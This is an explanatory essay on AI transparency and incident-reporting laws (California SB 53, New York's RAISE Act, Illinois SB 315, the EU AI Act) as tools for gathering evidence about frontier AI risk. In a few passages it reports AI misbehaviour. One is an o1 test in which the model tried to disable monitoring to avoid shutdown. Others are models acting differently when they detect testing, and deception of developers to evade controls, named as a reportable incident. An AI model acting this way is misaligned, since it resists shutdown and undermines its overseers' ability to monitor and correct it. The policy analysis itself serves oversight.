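# Transparency and reporting mandates as a source of evidence about AI risk

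## Why governments might regulate in order to learn

A government that wants to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can write two kinds of rule. A conduct rule requires or forbids a way of building, testing or releasing AI. A disclosure rule leaves those decisions to the developer, who must publish or report certain facts about them. Some disclosure rules, called evidence-generating mandates, exist mainly to inform later decisions by lawmakers and officials. California has had one in force since 1 January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually cited as SB 53. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of its implementation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

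Such laws cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models. California's law defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which in practice only a few very well-funded companies make.

### The evidence dilemma

Legislators have to make decisions about frontier models with uneven evidence. AI-made scams and fake intimate images are already well documented. But to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons, or whether humans could lose control of an AI system, researchers depend on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed expert opinion on these less certain harms and found that some experts put them decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),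 a review by more than 100 experts, describes this as an evidence dilemma, because acting early on AI risk may entrench bad rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Suppose a state senator in the spring of 2025 has to vote on a bill forbidding the release of any model that scores above a fixed mark on a test of biological knowledge. She might vote yes because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has just reported that its newest models are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and one of them, o3, has outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. But scores on exam-like tests can be a poor guide to what people achieve with a model in practice, and nobody knows how far the need for a laboratory, materials and manual skill would still stop a novice. The ban would also keep the model from scientists with honest uses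 for it. And the mark might become outdated. American and European officials sorted models by the computation used to train them, and developers then made large gains by letting models compute for longer in use, which a training threshold does not count.

Waiting is also risky, because the best AI systems improve from month to month while a major statute takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. OpenAI expected its models to cross its own high-risk threshold in the near future.

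Legislators can use a disclosure rule to act while evidence about AI risk is still limited. The rule can require developers to publish their test results and tell the state when something goes wrong. If the danger proves small, the companies have lost some staff time, but if it proves large, the legislature has a record from which to write a stricter rule, and perhaps a better idea of which test to put in it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the first objective of AI regulation should be to search for risks. However, a duty to report does not by itself stop a dangerous release, so legislators who choose it accept some exposure while the evidence comes in.

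### What developers know that governments do not

The argument depends on developers having evidence that governments can learn from. Developers hold at least four kinds that outsiders mostly lack.

Governments might first want to learn about the models that AI companies have not released. Leading companies have models more capable than those they sell, and they may use them internally for months, including for work on the next model. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists what a government would need to know about internally used models: their capabilities, how the company uses them, the safeguards around them and who is in charge.

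Developers also have the full logs of their tests, but the public usually sees only a summary. Some models now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result (evaluation awareness), and looking for signs of this requires the transcripts rather than the score.

Usage data is even harder to get. Companies that serve models over the internet can study how people use them, but few publish much about it. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. Their average scores were 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

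Last, developers have records of the safety problems that came up in training and after release. The nearest public equivalent that Bommasani and colleagues describe is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which finds incidents mostly by scanning the news and so is likely to miss events that no journalist hears about.

Outsiders cannot easily learn as much about AI models through their own research as the companies that build them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Independent researchers can test models that are already public, but many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers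 and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, permit much closer study, but their developers can see less of how people use them. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

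### The four basic kinds of disclosure

A **safety framework** is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each risk level. In early 2025, Anthropic's framework called for stricter protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need them. In May it released its Claude Opus 4 model with the protections in place, because it could not rule out that the model had this capability. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks during 2025, most without a legal duty to do so.

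The frameworks rely on **dangerous-capability evaluations**, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks. Google's framework sets a critical level for cyberattacks, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and an alert threshold below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold when Google tested it in 2025, and Google wrote that a revision might reach the critical level within a few months. Such evaluations give early warning, but they can miss a capability that the testers did not know how to draw out.

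Developers report their tests and safeguards for a model in a **system card**. OpenAI's card for its model o1 includes an experiment in which testers led the model to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Legislators have few other ways to learn about such results.

An **incident report** describes something that has already gone wrong and is sent to an authority that can compare it with other reports. Aviation has long used such reports, with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. SB 53 extends the practice to frontier models by requiring developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury.

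### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was mainly a set of conduct rules. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to write safety protocols and build in a full shutdown capability. They would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Maria Bustamante in the legal newsletter *IRIS*.

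Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Above all he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he accepted both sides of the evidence dilemma. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener's reply that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis.

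Newsom then turned to three experts: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report set out what should count as evidence and how a state might get more of it, but took no position on any specific bill.

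The group rejected the idea that a legislature must wait for observed harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode, and models, simulations and historical comparisons can all inform a law. The history of the internet is a warning about delay. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had pointed out the underlying weaknesses long before, but by the time the network became commercial, its insecure design was too well established to replace.

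The second point rested on two industries that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt, and much of the evidence came out only through lawsuits. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83% while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. The comparison is also loose because the tobacco companies concealed what they knew, whereas AI developers often do not know what their own models can do, and a disclosure law cannot reveal what nobody has yet found out. This limit is one reason the group wanted outside evaluators to test models alongside the developers.

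The group described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers understand the technology best, so the state relies on them to devise safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, then gives others the means to check. The group recommended public disclosure, legal protection for independent testers and whistleblowers, and a government system for incident reports that would start with a narrow list of harms and widen it as officials learn.

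Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations and as "very light-touch" compared with the earlier bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability, pre-training measures and annual audits. It mostly requires developers to publish information, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It still covers only the largest models, a limit Newsom had criticised in 2024. A badly placed threshold probably does less harm in a disclosure law than in a conduct rule, because no one loses a product over it, but the state learns little about models below the threshold.

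Without the audits, the law relies more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, wrote in November 2026 that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. People involved in the work have close ties to its subject. Cuéllar, who helped to write both studies, has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

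### What to ask of a disclosure regime

Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the new transparency and reporting rules were too recent for anyone to say how useful they would be. A first test is whether the rules reveal facts that outsiders lacked. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. Requiring companies to publish what they already publish may stop them from backsliding without adding much to what outsiders know.

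AI companies' safety claims are hard to compare and check. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each define their own danger levels and choose their own tests, so two companies can both announce that a model is below the threshold and mean different things. An outsider who has only the announcement cannot tell whether the testing was thorough.

Finally, the evidence that mandates produce may lead to little action. The United States Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal regulation followed in 1966, after lobbying by tobacco companies, and required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

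## What makes a disclosure rule an evidence-generating rule

An evidence-generating mandate is a legal duty to disclose or report whose purpose is to inform later government decisions. The requirement to print warnings on American cigarette packets was a disclosure rule but did not generate evidence, because the warnings only repeated what the Surgeon General had already announced and officials learned nothing from them.

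A company cannot drop a legal duty to disclose when disclosure becomes awkward. The mandate is meant to inform government, so it has failed if no official uses the reports, even when every company files on time.

Purpose is the hardest part to establish, since legislatures usually have several aims at once. In the opening findings of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature wants "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and early warning for policymakers, but also accountability, competition and public trust. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature presents transparency as the way to ensure safety and accountability, so the bill's backers probably also hoped that publicity would improve companies' behaviour.

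California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer was a lead writer of the California report behind the law, so the phrase is good evidence of what the law's designers intended.

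### Rules that look similar

Voluntary commitments can produce the same documents as a mandate. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compared government policies on AI transparency as of February 2024. The White House commitments and Canada's code of conduct were in effect but voluntary, while the European Union's AI Act was not yet in force and an American transparency bill was only a proposal. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Missing results are also hard to interpret under a voluntary system. If a company publishes no test results for a new model, it may have found something alarming, run no tests or been too busy to publish. Under a legal duty, officials can at least demand the missing document.

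Conduct rules can be broad or narrow. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" with a specific rule, such as a requirement that developers train models on human ratings of their answers. Specific rules are easier to enforce but soon go out of date. The paper recommends that governments start with principles, watch closely how developers apply them and become more specific over time, partly because regulators still have limited expertise and access to information. A conduct rule can therefore produce evidence as a by-product. After a bad result, though, a developer under a conduct rule may have to change or withdraw the model, while a reporting mandate only requires it to report what it found.

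Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Most countries license medicines this way, and manufacturers must submit trial results with their applications, so licensing may produce more evidence than any reporting law. But to rule on an application, a regulator must already know which results are good enough, and for frontier AI, governments mostly do not know that yet.

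Consumer warnings are for a different reader, the shopper who can put a packet back if the label shows too much fat. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that apply the nutrition-label idea to AI training data, and concludes that the required disclosures provide less protection than the laws suggest. A label has to be short and clear, but an evidence-generating mandate may require thousands of pages of test logs that no customer would read.

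Investor disclosure rules cover what matters to investors, which can leave out evidence that matters for public safety. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to add AI incidents, such as major outages and the loss of access to an essential outside model, to the events that companies must promptly report to investors. The test is whether an investor would care about the effect on operations, customers or earnings. An experiment in which an unreleased model gave useful advice on growing a pathogen could fail that test even if public health officials needed to know about it. Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, disclosed less about their finances and business than listed companies did.

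### Creating, moving and publishing evidence

A mandate can do three separate jobs, and a law that does one of them well may not do the others at all.

A disclosure rule creates evidence when it makes someone carry out a test or measurement that would not otherwise have happened. Casper and colleagues list 15 evidence-seeking policy objectives and argue that governments tend to neglect them when designing institutions. One is a duty to monitor how people use frontier models after release and report on the effects, which would require developers without such monitoring to start collecting the data. Casper and colleagues also include labelling AI-generated content because it helps investigators work out where a piece of content came from.

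A mandate transfers existing evidence when it makes a company tell the government something the company already knows. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the largest developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports and summaries, so the public cannot read them.

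Publishing lets outside experts look for mistakes and lets competitors compare themselves with one another. It can also reveal confidential details of how a firm operates. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, describes a company official who tried to reconstruct his own firm's production process from public data on emissions and permits, and came within a few percentage points. Confidential reporting avoids that problem, but then nobody outside government can check the reports.

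Many disclosure laws do little to create evidence. If a law requires developers to publish the results of all their tests for biological risk, a developer that has run no such tests can comply by publishing nothing.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known American disclosure rule of this type is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Congress created it in 1986, partly in response to disasters at Love Canal in New York and Bhopal in India, where residents had often not known which poisons local plants were handling. Until then the United States had no systematic record of toxic releases, according to Bui and Mayer (2003), *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. The statute, codified as *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), required manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees to file a form every year if they used, made or processed more than a set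 amount of a listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figures in a public database. The statute did not limit the releases themselves, but reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999.

The usual explanation is public pressure, and some evidence supports it. Major newspapers ran more than 430 reports on the data between 1988 and 1995, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed a list of the leading polluters with their names and addresses. According to a study that Cohen reviews, some companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions most. He also reports larger cuts in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. Corporate environmental managers told him that they followed their competitors' figures closely to see where their own company ranked.

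Other findings fit this explanation less well. Bui and Mayer studied house prices in Massachusetts, which they expected to respond if residents cared about the new information and could use it. Prices showed no significant reaction to the first release of data or to later reductions in pollution. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.5% after a large reduction. The reductions were also no larger where residents were better able or more willing to organise against a polluter. However, house prices are only an indirect measure of pressure on a company, because residents could have complained to a plant without affecting the value of their homes.

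Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found two further problems in a study of petroleum refineries. First, all companies' data came out on the same day, so anything else that moved the market that day affected them all, and earlier share-price studies had not allowed for this. After she corrected for it, the price falls among petroleum companies were no longer significant. Second, refineries seem to have cut toxic releases largely as a side effect of ordinary conduct rules on other air pollutants, since toxic releases fell as spending on those controls rose. Investors' response may also depend on the industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that they rewarded electric utilities for cutting emissions without penalising increases, but penalised chemical companies for increases without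 rewarding cuts.

Bui thought the TRI had probably contributed something to reductions in toxic releases, most likely because state and local governments used the data to regulate those releases more strictly. Refineries in states with their own goals for reducing toxics had significantly lower toxic releases relative to their output. The statute lists helping to develop "appropriate regulations, guidelines, and standards" among the uses of the reporting forms. If she is right, a law known for putting public pressure on companies worked partly as an evidence-generating mandate. But her study covers a single industry, and because nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, no one can compare plants before and after the law.

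The TRI data were weaker than their reputation suggests. Plants could report reasonable estimates and did not have to measure anything new, so the TRI mainly gathered and published what companies already knew or could work out. Bui reports that quality checks covered about 50 plants and that few people trust the first year's figures. Some plants reported totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Cohen reports that the EPA could take up to 18 months to release a year's data. Plants below the reporting thresholds did not appear, so a plant could drop out of the data while still polluting. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to examine how such thresholds affect the conclusions people can draw.

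Cohen warned that the success of the TRI might not carry over to other disclosure laws unless people understood why it had worked. If it worked through public pressure, that success may be hard to repeat with AI. A refinery's neighbours can oppose its next permit, but the people a dangerous model might harm could live anywhere and may never have heard of the company that built it. A disclosure law for frontier AI probably depends more on officials who read the reports and act on them.

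### A duty to follow one's own framework

One duty in SB 53 fits neither category neatly. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and "comply with" a safety framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain danger level until an outside team has tested the safeguards. If it releases such a model without the tests, it breaks the law. Because the duty here restricts the release of AI, it looks like a conduct rule.

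The law leaves each company to choose the danger level and the tests. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that it does not specify the standards or methods a framework must contain. One company could therefore promise much less than another and still comply fully. A company may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days.

The duty to comply also makes the frameworks more useful as evidence. Officials read a framework to find out what a company will do, and a promise the company may freely break is weak evidence of that. Together with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the duty gives officials some reason to believe what they read. It is probably best described as a conduct rule whose content the developer writes, which the legislature added to a disclosure rule to make the disclosures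 credible. It resembles the principle-based regulation that Schuett and colleagues recommend as a starting point, but they paired that with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and SB 53 requires no outside audit.

The arrangement could also reduce the evidence it is supposed to protect. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer firm promises, and the state learns little from a vague framework even if the company follows it perfectly. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code caps the fine at only $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the duty covers. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit might matter more, but the evidence from environmental law is unsettled. Cohen cites several studies in which bad environmental news lowered share prices by no more than the expected penalties and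 clean-up costs.

### What information is worth

Bui's general condition for disclosure laws is that the information must be new to someone who values it and will use it in a way that affects the company. Decision theorists have a related measure, the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected loss falls from getting the information before deciding.

In an example with invented numbers, a legislature believes there is a 20% chance that a certain AI risk is serious. If it is serious and nobody regulates it, it will cause $40 billion in damage. A conduct rule would prevent all of the damage but would cost $10 billion whether or not the risk is serious.

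Without more information, the legislature can pass the rule and lose 10, or do nothing and face a 20% chance of losing 40, which is an average loss of 8. It therefore does nothing. Passing the rule would be the better choice only if the chance of serious harm were above 25%, because 25% of 40 is 10. If the legislature could find out for certain before voting whether the harm would occur, it would pass the rule only in the 20% of cases that needed it, for an average loss of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

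Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a mandated test raises an alarm in 70% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones. The legislature will then see a true alarm 14% of the time and a false one 16% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the risk is serious is about 47%, so the rule is worth passing. Without an alarm, the chance is about 9%, and the legislature does nothing. Passing the rule 30% of the time costs 3 on average. The test also misses serious risks in 6% of all cases, at a loss of 40 each, which adds 2.4. The expected loss is 5.4, which is 2.6 less than without the test. If testing and reporting cost society more than 2.6, the mandate would not be worth having.

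Suppose developers withhold half of the true alarms. The false alarms still lead to unnecessary rules, and many more of the serious cases go unnoticed.

| What the legislature learns before voting | Average cost of the rule | Average damage not prevented | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The truth | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Test results, all reported | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Test results, half of true alarms withheld | 2.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

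Losing half of the true alarms cuts the test's value from 2.6 to 0.5, a drop of about four-fifths. If developers withheld more than about 62% of the true alarms, the legislature would do better to ignore the alarms altogether.

Complete information can also have no value if it would not change the legislature's decision. Suppose a weaker test catches 50% of serious cases and raises a false alarm in 40% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of serious harm is about 24%, just under the 25% at which the rule becomes worthwhile. The legislature learns something about the risk but would reject the rule whatever the result, so its expected loss is still 8. Even a perfect test would leave the loss at 8 if the legislature had already decided to reject any rule.

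Congress took some precautions against this with the TRI. It ordered the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, to report by June 1991 on how much governments and the public had used the data, and for what purposes. The EPA also had to check how much people used the forms before it could let plants report less often. The Department of Technology's yearly review under SB 53 is narrower, covering the definitions of the models and companies subject to the law.

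## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to disclose

California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose safety information, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their definitions and long passages of text. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models, and developers give most of the information it requires to officials rather than the public. It also requires developers to run tests, which the state laws mostly leave up to the companies.

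### California

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its parent company's revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its models and report critical safety incidents, but most of the other duties apply only to large developers.

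Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law, as reproduced by AGORA, defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count. Because the definition is so narrow, the law will produce little evidence about fake intimate images or ordinary scams.

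A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that determine a model's output). The company must review the framework at least once a year.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Most need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card. Because only summaries of the assessments are required, a company can keep its test transcripts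 private.

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, because the duty starts when outsiders get access to the model for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, without needing its consent.

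The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

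Only the last kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief, since the state's form is only required to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also submit reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's official reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

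Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Office of Emergency Services may share confidential incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about them. The statute gives no such express permission to share the confidential summaries about internal use, and it restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators deciding whether to regulate internal use therefore cannot count on seeing these summaries.

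California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only large developers are liable for it and only the attorney general can sue for it. A start-up that had raised enormous sums from investors but had almost no revenue would break the law if it trained a frontier model and concealed a critical safety incident, yet SB 53 sets no fine for it. New York and Illinois copied this gap in their own laws.

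### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier text that would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the final act uses California's thresholds instead. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

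*Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from the New York Governor's Office, quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the act, as saying that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action". That comes close to defining a mandate meant to generate evidence, though Governor Hochul stressed holding developers accountable.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers find evidence in their logs on a Monday morning that a model has been deceiving them to get around its monitoring, and by that evening they have good reason to think this qualifies. The company must report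 it by Thursday evening, even if it needs another month to work out what happened. Under California's SB 53, the same company would have 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word the act does not define.

A report written within three days will often be incomplete or wrong. All three states allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, but none requires it. New York could therefore learn about incidents sooner than California and still have little information about their causes.

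New York has the same 24-hour notice rule for imminent danger to life as California. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), this notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

New York also added a registration system. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. Unlike a licensing system, the act gives officials no say over whether the model is safe enough. The statement contains the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. Officials can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false. They must also publish a list of the companies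 that have filed, which SB 53 does not require, so the public will be able to see which large developers accept that the law covers them.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body in New York's Department of Financial Services, runs the system. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. Its staff is still small. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Governor Hochul had just appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who joined department staff already working on the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

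Large developers must send DIGIT the same quarterly summaries on internal use that California requires. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance asks for them within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. DIGIT may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, but the act exempts both from public records requests. Starting in January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

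New York's DIGIT may consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. The act's example is information gathered after an incident, so if the 72-hour reports contain too little detail, the office could ask for follow-up reports without a new statute. In California, SB 53 authorises the emergency office to make regulations only about recognising equivalent federal rules.

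The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general has to bring the case, and the act does not let members of the public sue.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Sources differ on when its duties begin. A National Law Review summary dates most of them, including transparency and incident reports, to 1 January 2028, while The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the law takes effect at the start of 2027.

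The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of its main duties start later. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year from that date, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The act sets no later date for the transparency reports, quarterly summaries, incident reports or ban on misleading statements, so these start in 2027.

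Illinois will require transparency reports a year before it requires frameworks, yet a large developer's reports must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. A company might therefore argue that it has nothing to summarise in 2027. This argument would probably not help much, since any developer large enough to be subject to the Illinois duty is also subject to California's.

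Illinois's requirements otherwise closely follow California's and New York's. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. Large developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's, but they must renew it every year. The penalties are the same as New York's. The public will see published frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audit reports, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries.

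Illinois also requires companies to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which California and New York do not. The stated aim is to make claims about models easier to verify. Software can compare hundreds of these files quickly, but the act does not prescribe common tests or units, so companies may still report different things.

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The act has no revenue test, so a small company with such a model has the same duties as a large one.

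Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These rules partly regulate conduct, but they also produce evidence because developers have to run the tests.

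The EU's AI Act gives little detail about the tests and reports it requires. The Commission filled some of the gaps with a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter is voluntary, but following it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that do not sign must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

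The European Union's rules give officials much more information than the public. Signatories of the Code write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. When they release a model, they also send the office a report that describes its risks and safeguards and explains why they consider the risks acceptable. The Code asks them to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the AI Act itself, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but the detailed technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request.

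The AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then update the office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These rules are probably better for learning from incidents than the American ones, which let a company stop after its first short report.

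The European list of incidents is also broader. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, but a company that had signed the Code would have five days to report it to the AI Office.

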